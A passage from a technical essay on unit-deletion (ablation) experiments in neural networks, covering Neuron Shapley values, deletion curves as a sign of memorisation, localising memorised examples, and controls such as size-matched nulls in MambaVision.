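Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the DeepMind result. Morcos and colleagues also calculated correlations within each layer, and in their CIFAR-10 network they didn't find the positive relationship that Amjad and colleagues did.

Differences between the networks may explain some of this. The CIFAR-10 network that Morcos and colleagues tested had filters and batch normalisation, whereas Amjad and colleagues tested no networks with filters and got inconclusive results with batch normalisation. The closest match between the studies is the MNIST network, for which Morcos and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.095 over both hidden layers together. That figure could hide a stronger positive relationship within each layer.

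Cumulative deletion is also biased, because identical units have the same score and are therefore deleted one after the other. Suppose a layer consists of ten pairs of identical units, and each pair carries a different, equally important signal. Deleting the ten highest-scoring units removes five complete pairs and their signals. Deleting ten units at random removes only about 2.4 complete pairs on average, because it often leaves one copy of a pair in place. Ranked deletion therefore does about twice as much damage, even though every unit is equally important.

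In this example, deleting the ten lowest-scoring units would also remove five signals. Copies alone would therefore make deletion in either ranked order more damaging than random deletion, as happened with KL selectivity in the second layer of the FashionMNIST network. They can't explain the more common result, in which deleting low-scoring units did less damage than deleting random ones. That result is better evidence that the scores are related to importance in these networks. Leavitt and Morcos think the cumulative results suggest that selectivity is "mildly beneficial", which seems about right for small ReLU networks without batch normalisation.

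### Neuron Shapley

A deletion curve depends on the order in which the units go. Ghorbani and Zou remove this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. Their method, Neuron Shapley, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's reward fairly among its members. If V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in the set S work, and n is the number of units, the value of unit i is

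φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. |S| is the number of units in the set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula therefore averages unit i's contribution over all sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. The result equals the drop in performance from deleting unit i, averaged over all possible orders of deleting the units.

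Deleting A makes the toy network get one more picture wrong only if A′ is already gone. A′ is deleted before A in half of all orders, so A's value is 0.5, and so is that of A′. Deleting B makes the network get one more picture wrong in every order, so B's value is 1. These three values add up to 2, the difference between the three pictures the intact network gets right and the one it gets right with no units left. Deleting each unit on its own would give values of 0 for A, 0 for A′ and 1 for B.

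Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it has three properties. A unit that never changes the performance gets a value of zero, two interchangeable units get the same value, and a unit's value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values for each measure.

The number of sets doubles with each extra unit, so nobody can calculate the values exactly for Inception-v3's 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou estimate them with three shortcuts:

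- They draw random orders, delete the filters one by one and average the drop at each filter's turn.
- They stop following an order once performance falls below a threshold, because further deletions in a ruined network cost almost nothing. This makes the calculation nearly ten times faster.
- They keep a range of plausible values for each filter and continue measuring only those that might still belong on either side of the cut-off for the top 100. This gives another speed-up of nearly ten times.

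In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the rankings from the faster sampling and ordinary random sampling had a correlation of 0.988.

Ghorbani and Zou used half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to estimate the values and the other half to test the deletions. Deleting the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and deleting 20 lowered it to 8%. With 30 filters deleted, less than 0.2% of the total, the network did no better than guessing. Deleting 20 random filters didn't change its accuracy.

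The random filters are a weak comparison. Many of the most valuable filters were in the early layers, which contain relatively few of Inception-v3's filters, so randomly chosen filters come mostly from later layers. Random filters from the same layers would be a fairer control. Ghorbani and Zou did compare their Shapley values with a ranking from single deletions, and the Shapley values were more effective at finding the filters important to one class. They also found that a leading gradient-based method needed about twice as many deletions as theirs to reduce overall accuracy to chance.

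The most valuable early filters responded to white or black areas and to textures such as vertical stripes, and later ones to how colourful or crowded a picture was. These features are easy to understand, but none of them is a class. Ghorbani and Zou didn't calculate class selectivity, so their results don't directly show whether these filters are selective, though pictures of many classes can be colourful or crowded.

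A unit's value can also be negative, which means it tends to make performance worse. Ghorbani and Zou looked for such filters in a network that classifies faces by gender, using a test set with equal numbers of black and white women and men. Deleting the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9% and only slightly lowered accuracy on the kind of faces used in training.

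The Shapley value gives each unit a single number, so it can't show which units are copies of one another. In the toy network, a unit with no copy could also score 0.5, as A does, if deleting it always did half as much damage as deleting B. Finding the copies still requires deleting units together.

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, use the same formula and shortcuts to help a network keep what it has learned. Training a network on a new task often ruins its performance on earlier ones. After each task, they estimate the values of the filters in an 18-layer residual network, freeze the weights of the most valuable ones and let later training change only the rest. On ImageNet, divided into ten tasks, the final network had an accuracy of 41.3%, the highest among the methods they compared that don't store old pictures. Their results suggest that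 the values are good enough to choose which filters to protect, although accuracy fell to 25.6% when they divided the same classes into 50 tasks.

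## Using deletion to detect memorisation

DeepMind's second main claim is that, as units are deleted, accuracy falls faster in a network that has memorised its training pictures than in one that can also classify new pictures. If this holds generally, researchers could detect memorisation by deleting units at random, without needing new pictures.

### Shuffled labels

To make a network memorise, researchers shuffle the labels of some or all of its training pictures. Each class keeps the same number of pictures, and a picture of a cat may now be labelled "truck". Nothing in the picture indicates the new label, so the network can give the "right" answer only by learning that particular picture. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary networks can memorise whole datasets this way, and Morcos and colleagues replicated the result on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A network trained on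 fully shuffled labels can get nearly every training picture "right" and still do no better than guessing on new ones.

Morcos and colleagues argue that a network that memorises random labels should depend on more of its units than one that learns a general rule. They base this on minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A rule about the shapes of digits can cover thousands of pictures, but the shortest description of random labels is a list of them. For the 60,000 training pictures in MNIST, the list takes about 60,000 × log₂ 10, or 199,000 bits. A memorising network therefore has to store more information, which should take up more of its capacity and more of its units, so a random deletion is more likely to hit a unit that the network needs.

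They also assume that memorising takes up a non-negligible share of the network's capacity. If memorising used 1% of the units and learning the rule used 0.1%, most random deletions would affect neither. The assumption might fail in a large network. Even their MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, has about 670,000 weights, more than three for every bit in the list of labels.

Storing more information also may not require more units, since a network could instead adjust the same weights more finely. And a network that has learned a simple rule could spread it over all its units. Networks also can't be sorted strictly into those that memorise and those that learn rules, because the layers of a memorising network can still contain general information about the classes. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers trained networks on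 shuffled labels and then built simple classifiers on the outputs of their layers. In several cases, a single classifier did well on both the shuffled training labels and the true labels of new pictures.

### Deleting units from memorising networks

Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with different fractions of the labels shuffled, then deleted units in random order. They measured accuracy on the training images, using the labels used in training, because a network trained on random labels has no useful accuracy on test images. Accuracy therefore starts near 100% for every network and falls to chance as units are deleted. They deleted units from both hidden layers of the MNIST network, but only from the last three layers of the other two.

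On all three datasets, accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, but a network with more shuffled labels was sometimes less fragile than one with fewer. Differences between individual networks may partly explain this. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks which had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new pictures, depending on their starting weights.

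Deleting units tests only the directions that coincide with single units. To test others, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of all the units at once, which shifts a layer's activity in a random direction. They scaled the noise to the usual spread of each unit's output and gradually increased it. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the noise again did more harm after training on shuffled labels, so memorising networks are fragile in general, not just when they lose single units.

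Both results have another possible explanation, which doesn't involve the number of units. If a memorising network usually scores the right class above the next one by only a small margin, any disturbance would change many of its answers, even if it used no more units than a network with larger margins.

Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so experiments with them don't show whether deletion can detect differences between normally trained networks. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. They differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The five networks that did best on new pictures withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

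The 200 networks fell into distinct clusters, and fragility did not rise steadily with error on new pictures across the whole set. Within clusters, however, networks with higher error also tended to be more fragile. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers deliberately varied the learning rate to get networks that generalised to different degrees. The learning rate could affect both generalisation and fragility without either causing the other.

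### The area under the deletion curve

A whole curve is awkward to compare across hundreds of networks, so Morcos and colleagues reduced each one to the area under it. If both axes run from 0 to 1, this is the average accuracy over all fractions of deleted units. Two invented networks with ten classes show how it works:

| Share of units deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
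| Robust network | 100% | 98% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Fragile network | 100% | 68% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 0.42 |

Both networks classify every training picture correctly before any deletion, so training accuracy can't distinguish them, but the area can.

One proposed use of the area is early stopping, which means ending training before the network starts to memorise. Engineers usually set some labelled pictures aside and stop when the loss on these begins to rise. Measuring the area requires only training pictures, which would help when labels are scarce. In a network trained on MNIST, the area began to fall when the training and test losses began to diverge. In a CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between the area and the test loss during training was −0.728, so a larger area tended to accompany a lower loss.

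This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was measured across successive stages of the same training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be strongly correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. The matching turning points in the MNIST network are more relevant to early stopping, because the engineer needs to know when to stop training.

The other proposed use is choosing training settings. Morcos and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings, including learning rate and batch size (the number of pictures per training step), and trained two CIFAR-10 networks with each. The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and chose the one with the largest area:

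| The chosen setting was among the | Using the area | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| best 1 of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| best 10 | 98% | 21% |

Choosing by area rarely found the best setting, but the chosen setting was on average only about one percentage point less accurate. Some of this success could be trivial unless one corrects the area for the starting accuracy. With a bad learning rate, a network may hardly learn even its training pictures, so its curve starts low and its test accuracy is low too. Ordinary training accuracy would also identify such settings as bad, without any deletion.

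*AL2* (2020) used the area to evaluate a training method that adds a penalty based on activations to the loss. The areas were consistent with the study's other evidence that the method improves generalisation. But at one stage of training, networks with the penalty had a larger area than networks without it, even though the two performed similarly. The area might have revealed a difference that accuracy didn't yet show, or the penalty might have made the networks more robust to deletion without making them generalise better.

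### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout protects a network against deletion only up to the share of neurons dropped in training. Morcos and colleagues found that when more than this share was deleted, networks trained on images of digits with shuffled labels became much more fragile than those trained with true labels. The networks trained with true labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout rate.

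The copies that dropout encourages can explain this difference. Suppose a memorising network keeps three copies of some information in different units. If a share p of the units is missing at random, the chance of losing all three copies is about p³. With 20% dropout in training, this chance is 0.8%, so a fourth copy would hardly lower the training loss. But the chance rises to 12.5% when half the units are deleted, and to 51% when 80% are. Dropout therefore protects the information without reducing how much the network has to store. It did make memorising harder, since networks with shuffled labels took longer to train and fitted their labels less well at higher dropout rates.

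Batch normalisation improved robustness to deletion more generally. Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without, and those with it were consistently and substantially more robust. Their feature maps were also less selective, which suggests that batch normalisation stops networks from concentrating information about a class in a few units. But batch normalisation changes training in other ways too, so the experiment can't show that lower selectivity caused the robustness.

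### Comparisons with other measures

A generalisation measure is a quantity that predicts how well a network will do on new pictures. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) compared several of these measures on 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They cited the DeepMind result but didn't test the area under the deletion curve. Their own measure, prunability, is the smallest share of its weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. To measure it, they set weights to zero, starting with the smallest, and didn't retrain the network.

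Prunability scored 0.65 on Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. It therefore ordered about 82% of pairs correctly. Deleting random weights instead of the smallest gave 0.58. The best score, 0.81, came from a measure of the margin, which is how far the training pictures are from the boundaries between classes. This result fits the idea that small margins explain much of the fragility of memorising networks, but doesn't test that idea directly.

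Prunability predicted generalisation mostly because of differences in dropout. When Kuhn and colleagues compared networks that differed in only one setting, the correlation was 0.70 for dropout rate, 0.23 for depth, 0.16 for width and practically zero for two other settings, with an average of 0.22 across the five settings. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so it can improve both generalisation and resistance to pruning without one causing the other. The area under the deletion curve could also be related to generalisation mostly because dropout affects both.

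Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, got what looks like the opposite of DeepMind's result: networks that generalised better were more sensitive to deletion. They chose a class and ranked the units in the last convolutional layer by their activity on its training pictures. Then they deleted units from the most active to the least active, and again in the opposite order. From the two curves they calculated

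ζ = (n + m) / 2M

where M is the number of units in the layer, n is how many of the most active units they had to delete to reduce accuracy on the class to chance, and m is how many of the most active units were left when accuracy peaked in the opposite order. A low ζ means that the class depends on a few very active units. In 80 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, ζ was lower in networks that generalised better.

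The two results are compatible because the deletion orders differ. Suppose a class depends on 10 of a layer's 512 units. Deleting the 10 most active units could stop the network recognising that class, while deleting 10 random units would remove an average of only 0.2 important units. When the labels are random, the pictures in a class have nothing in common, so no small group of units can identify them all. A claim that a network is robust to deletion therefore means little unless it includes the order in which the units were deleted.

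Zhao and Zhang combined ζ with the area between the two curves to estimate the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. In the 72 CIFAR-100 networks they used to fit the formula, the correlation between the estimated and actual gaps was 0.979. On ImageNet, the correlation between ζ alone and the gap was 0.998, but this came from only five networks, which differed in settings such as dropout.

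### Finding the units behind a memorised picture

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) looked for the units that a network needs for one picture, whereas deletion curves average over many. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to wrong ones. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training pictures, they used gradients to find the unit that mattered most to that picture but little to others. They set that unit to zero and repeated the process until the network changed its answer. They averaged the network's output over five noisy copies of the picture so that a tiny change couldn't easily flip the answer.

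Changing the network's answer took an average of 5.1 deletions for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. This supports DeepMind's claim that memorised answers are more fragile, and because both kinds of picture went through the same network, differences between networks can't explain the gap. The deletions for mislabelled pictures also reduced accuracy on the rest of the training set by less, partly because there were fewer of them.

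Maini and colleagues conclude that a few units are often responsible for memorising a picture, but the small number of deletions needed to change the network's answer doesn't prove this. Suppose a picture of a cat labelled "truck" scores 5.0 for "truck" and 4.6 for "cat", because the network still detects the cat's fur and ears. Removing just over 0.4 from the "truck" score changes the answer, even if dozens of other units also contribute to that score. For a correctly labelled cat, the "cat" score might lead by 6.0, which would take many more deletions to remove.

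Maini and colleagues found the critical units scattered over many layers, in much the same way for mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures, whereas earlier studies had placed memorisation in the last few layers. Maini's team also reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained only that layer on correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, accuracy on the mislabelled pictures returned to nearly 100%, so the other layers must have contained enough information to recover the wrong labels. DeepMind's curves for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which involve only the last three layers, may therefore miss much of the memorisation.

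The number of deletions could help find labelling mistakes. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled picture, it would identify the mislabelled one about 89% of the time. Two existing methods, based on how early a network learns a picture and how quickly it forgets the picture, achieved 87% and 93%.

In a further experiment, Maini and colleagues forced memorisation into chosen units. Their "example-tied dropout" keeps some units active throughout training and assigns each picture a few others, which are active only when the network trains on that picture. Afterwards, they deleted all the picture-specific units:

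| CIFAR-10 pictures | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures with wrong labels | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Training pictures with right labels | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test pictures | 79.3% | 82.7% |

In the first row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the wrong label, so 3.1% means the network had lost almost everything it had memorised. Many of the correctly labelled pictures it now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous. The experiment shows that training can confine memorisation to particular units, but not that ordinary training does so. In image generators, *Finding NeMo* (2024) found that deleting one neuron was enough to stop the copying of some training pictures, but that the most strongly memorised ones involved many neurons in several layers.

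In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024), Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues adapted the class selectivity index to measure selectivity for single pictures. Their score compares a unit's average response to altered versions of one training picture with its average response to all the others. Most units in the later layers of a network trained with labels were more selective for a class than for a single picture, while most units in a network trained without labels were more selective for single pictures.

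They then deleted 10% of the units in every layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, and trained a simple classifier on its output. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 53.0% when they deleted the highest-scoring units, to 58.1% for random units and to 62.6% for the lowest-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that memorisation helps the network with later tasks. But the high-scoring units were also the most important for two other datasets, which the network hadn't seen in training. These units may simply detect rare features that are useful in many pictures, in which case a high score isn't a sure sign of memorisation.

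### Larger and newer classifiers

No one seems to have published a test of the area under the deletion curve as a measure of generalisation in large modern image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues showed that training a 50-layer ImageNet network on shuffled labels makes it more fragile to deletion, but they tested the measure as a guide to early stopping and choosing settings only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They said that more complicated datasets would need further work.

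Such a test would be possible with a vision transformer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained one with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10% of the pictures random labels. It classified 68.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 77.2% for the same design trained without random labels. They divided the weight matrices into components, rather than deleting units, according to how sharply the average loss over many pictures rises when the weights change along each component. In the last layer, the 10% of components with the sharpest rise responded more than twice as strongly to normal pictures as to memorised ones. They think memorisation is probably spread widely over the network, so deleting single units may be a poor way to find it in a transformer.

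A test should also check that the area doesn't change for unrelated reasons. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, show that the path norm, a measure based on the sizes of a network's weights, can change in this way. Switching a 50-layer network from one common training algorithm to another changed its path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while its error on new pictures hardly changed.

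## Checking that the damage comes from what was deleted

Accuracy can fall after a deletion because the network has lost information about the picture. It can also fall because the replacement value misleads the later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing can make a unit look important even if the network doesn't use what the unit computes. Morcos and colleagues warned that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably hurt performance badly.

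The register tokens in the DINO networks were an example of this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the same problem when a signal hardly varies between inputs but later parts of a network use it like a bias.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a real output from another picture doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that for one class, the outputs of two units always lie within a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, one picture gives the outputs (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If the experimenter runs the second picture but takes the first unit's output from the first picture, the result is (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle even though each output is normal on its own. With enough replacements,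 this happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if later layers are unaffected, but it distorts the experiment if it activates a pathway that real pictures never use. Suppose units X and Y have the same output for every real picture, and a later unit outputs max(0, Y − X) and adds to the dog score. The later unit outputs zero for every real picture. Setting X to zero switches it on whenever Y is positive, and the network may then label a cat as a dog, although neither X nor Y ever helped it classify anything.

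Measuring how far an intervention moves a layer from its usual outputs may not reveal such cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in language models. They planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all their normal test sentences, then altered the models' internal signals to produce a chosen answer. On one of their two tasks, two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying which successes depended on a planted pathway. Forcing the later neurons back into their normal ranges and checking how much of the effect disappeared worked much better, but even this was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. These interventions weren't deletions, so the figures may not apply to image classifiers. Still, a small distance doesn't guarantee that a result is sound, and the controls below compare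 damage instead.

### Random units from the same layer

The usual control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen units. In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, researchers zeroed units selective for emotions in a network trained to recognise objects. Performance at recognising emotions fell by as much as 80%, while zeroing an equal number of random units had almost no effect. So the number of deleted units can't explain the damage, although differences in how active the units were might explain it.

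The random units should come from the same layer, since deletions do more damage in some layers than in others. There should also be several random sets. The median or spread of their results is more informative than the mean, which one unusual set can distort. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed random sets of six layers from a language model. Perplexity, a measure of error, rose to 204,370 for a set that included the critical first layer, but averaged 350 for sets without it. If one of five sets includes that layer, the mean is about 41,000, which is far from the result for any of the sets.

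Another approach is to measure how many randomly chosen units must be deleted to cause the same damage. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) did this for a small set of "keystone" neurons whose deletion ruined a language model. When neurons were deleted at random, the model's accuracy didn't fall to zero on all four tests until almost 10% of all neurons were gone.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) also matched the strength of the disturbance in its control. When the researchers added noise to features (directions in the network's activity) that they had identified as important, the loss rose by 1.45 to 3.40. The same noise in an equal number of other features raised it by at most 0.0058. The amount of noise therefore can't explain the difference, but it's still unclear whether the important features carried needed information or were just in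 places where the network is sensitive to noise.

### Real outputs and separate pictures

Replacing a unit's output with its output on another picture rules out an abnormal replacement value as the cause of the damage. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this method, like replacing the output with its mean, also removes only information that varies between inputs and preserves anything constant that later layers use. But another picture's output can still give later layers wrong information, so a second replacement value is a useful check. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), deleting neurons important to one kind of task damaged performance on that task more than deleting other neurons did, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the output on an alternative input.

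Using the same pictures to choose units and to measure the damage from deleting them would exaggerate the damage, so Bau and colleagues ranked units on the training pictures. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* instead used a special set of pictures to find units selective for categories such as faces, and measured the damage on ImageNet's validation pictures.

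### Intervals and many tests

Most single deletions have tiny effects, so the experimenter needs a precise comparison. Suppose a network classifies 82% of pictures correctly. If the experimenter tests it on 50,000 pictures before a deletion and on a different 50,000 afterwards, the difference in accuracy has a standard error (its typical error from the chance choice of pictures) of

√(2 × 0.82 × 0.18 / 50,000) = 0.24 percentage points

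Now suppose the experimenter uses the same pictures both times, and the deletion turns 1% of the answers from right to wrong and about 1% from wrong to right. The standard error is then √(0.02 / 50,000), or 0.06 percentage points. Using the same pictures makes the comparison four times as precise because only changed answers contribute to the error.

A bootstrap gives an interval for the difference. A program draws 50,000 pictures from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

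Testing many units also produces false alarms. If none of 512 units has an effect, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will still pick out about 26 of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they didn't correct for the number of tests, they found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

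The Holm correction deals with this by sorting the p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

This correction determines how many random sets a study needs. A deletion that does more damage than all k random sets has a p-value of 1/(k + 1), the lowest possible. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested 16 groups of neurons in a language model, each against 320 random sets, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/321, just below the required 0.05/16. At the end of training, eight groups did more damage than every random set, so they passed the correction. Testing every unit in a 512-unit layer this way would take at least 10,239 random deletions.

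Hod and colleagues used only 19 random groups per comparison, so no single group could have passed such a correction. They instead combined the results for all the groups in a network into one test, which takes much less computation but can't show which groups are important.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating an analysis on a network with random weights. This control has limited use for deletion, because a random classifier's accuracy is already at chance. But the control could show how many units would count as selective under a given measure before any training.

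### Size-matched nulls in MambaVision

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) directly tests whether any disturbance of the same size, in the same place, would do the same damage, which none of the controls so far does. The tests use all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers whose later stages contain two kinds of block. Attention blocks mix information between patches, as in a vision transformer, while Mamba blocks scan the patches in order and keep a running summary. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six of each and an accuracy of 82.19%.

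Kousar and Zia deleted whole blocks, not neurons. They replaced a block's output with its mean over 256 pictures and left the residual connection around it intact. This adds a disturbance to the signal that passes through the network:

Δ = mean output − actual output

For each deletion, they made a size-matched null by shuffling the channels of Δ, the separate numbers a block outputs for each patch. If Δ is (3, −1, 0), a shuffled version is (0, 3, −1). Both have a length of √10 and enter the network at the same point, but the shuffled version no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They averaged the damage over ten shuffles. If the real deletion does more damage than the null, the extra damage depends on what the block computed.

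They repeated the test on two networks without Mamba blocks, Swin-T and DeiT-Small:

| Percentage points of accuracy | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from deleting one block | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
| Real minus null damage, averaged over blocks | −0.02 | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Largest excess of real damage | 0.19 | 1.01 | 4.22 |
| Largest excess of null damage | 0.16 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
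| Blocks with a clear difference, out of 12 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

In MambaVision-T, real and null damage were nearly the same. The 90% interval for the average difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to treat any difference within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent, so this is evidence of similarity and not just a failure to find a difference. Deleting the block that would normally count as the most important did 1.13 points of damage, the most of any block, but its null did 1.29 points.

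The damage depended heavily on where the disturbance was applied. Disturbances of about the same size relative to the signal caused a drop of 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. Attention blocks always follow the Mamba blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from the type of block or its place in the network.

The average difference is also close to zero in DeiT-Small, but only because large differences in opposite directions cancel. Deleting its second layer lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and the null lowered it by 5.4, so a large part of the damage depended on content. But in the first layer, the real deletion lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the null by 10.1, so a null can evidently do a lot of harm itself. Kousar and Zia suggest that shuffling moves large values into channels that normally have small ones. They therefore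 tried a second null in MambaVision-T, which flips the signs of randomly chosen channels but keeps every value's size. It gave nearly the same average difference as shuffling, −0.005 points.

A block that costs only 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 4 points, so they also compared the differences with the damage itself:

R = √(Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d²)

Here d is a block's real damage, C is d minus the block's null damage, v is the part of C² expected from sampling noise, and the sums run over the blocks. R was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, MambaVision-T is much like Swin-T. The figure for DeiT-Small is misleadingly high, because squaring C ignores its sign and about three quarters of the top sum comes from the first layer, where the null did more damage than the real deletion. Leaving out that layer reduces R to about 0.46.

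These results also depend on the pictures, since a block whose content hardly seems to matter for clean photographs can matter for noisy ones. When Kousar and Zia added noise to 10,000 photographs, deleting the first Mamba block lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than its null did.

### Accuracy, rank and log-probability

Kousar and Zia measured damage in three ways: by accuracy, by the log-probability of the right class, and by the right class's rank among the 1,000 scores. These can disagree because log-probability also depends on how confident the network is. Halving all the scores shows this:

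| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Halved scores | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The order of the classes hasn't changed, so accuracy and rank haven't either. But the loss rises by 0.27 if the picture shows a cat and falls by 0.23 if it shows a dog. Rank can also change when accuracy doesn't. If the right class drops from second place to fiftieth, accuracy stays the same because the answer was already wrong.

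In MambaVision-T, whether a block's real deletion looked worse than its null in accuracy was almost unrelated to whether it looked worse in log-probability. For the last attention block, the real deletion lowered accuracy more, while the null lowered log-probability more. Real and null deletions had nearly the same effect on rank. Kousar and Zia conclude that the differences in log-probability mostly reflect changes in confidence. MambaVision-T is unusually underconfident: its average top probability is 0.61, but it is right 82% of the time. A disturbance that sharpens its scores can therefore raise the average log-probability of the right class while making more answers wrong.

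This matters for the studies of selective units because Morcos and colleagues and Kanda and colleagues ordered units by the change in loss. Some units whose deletion slightly lowered the loss in AlexNet may have affected only the network's confidence. Reporting rank as well would help settle this.

### Deleting all blocks of one type

Deleting all six Mamba blocks of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, which is 3.7 times the sum of the drops from deleting each block alone. Deleting all six attention blocks lowered it by 20.6 points, 7.0 times the corresponding sum. Across the three sizes of MambaVision, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

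Redundancy would explain this, but so might the larger total disturbance. Two disturbances of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point in the same direction, but only to √2 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each block's channels differently would destroy any alignment between the disturbances, so Kousar and Zia also ran a null that used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage. This reduced performance by 1.8 points for the Mamba blocks and 7.8 for the attention blocks, so most of the damage from the real group deletions depended on content.

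For pairs of blocks, however, the damage from aligned nulls compounded about as much as the damage from real deletions in three of the four pairs with the strongest joint effect. Without a comparison to such a null, joint damage that exceeds the summed damage of two single deletions is therefore weak evidence of redundancy, for pairs of units as well as blocks.

Testing blocks together also showed the importance of a feature that seemed minor in tests of single blocks. Mamba blocks adjust their scanning to each picture. Making the scanning the same for every picture in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, but doing this in all the Mamba blocks did 20% to 32% as much damage as deleting them, depending on the size of the model. To check that their method could detect such a dependence, Kousar and Zia applied it to a small language model that has to adjust its scanning to copy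 random text. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero. This was a positive control, a test on a case where the effect should appear, and researchers need one before claiming that a deletion did no damage.

The study's main limits are that it covers one family of hybrid networks, with one trained copy of each size, and provides no direct evidence about individual units.

### A size-matched null for one unit

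Kousar and Zia's method needs changes before it can work for a single unit, and the changes described here are a suggestion. Setting a feature map to zero subtracts the whole map from its own channel. Shuffling the channels would subtract it from another unit's map instead, which could produce negative outputs that never occur after a ReLU. Flipping the sign of the change would add the map to its own channel, doubling the unit's output. This is a useful comparison because it disturbs the network by the same amount as setting the map to zero but keeps the information. However, doubling the signal for beds might cause mistakes of its own.

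A third option is to delete random units from the same layer until they remove as much in total as deleting the chosen unit does. If the chosen unit outputs 5 at some position, deleting two others that output 3 and 4 there removes the same amount, √(3² + 4²) = 5. In practice one would match the average size over many pictures and positions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) did something similar in a language model, adding random features to the control set until removing them changed the model's internal signal by about as much as the real deletion. The weakness of this option is that it also removes the other units' information.

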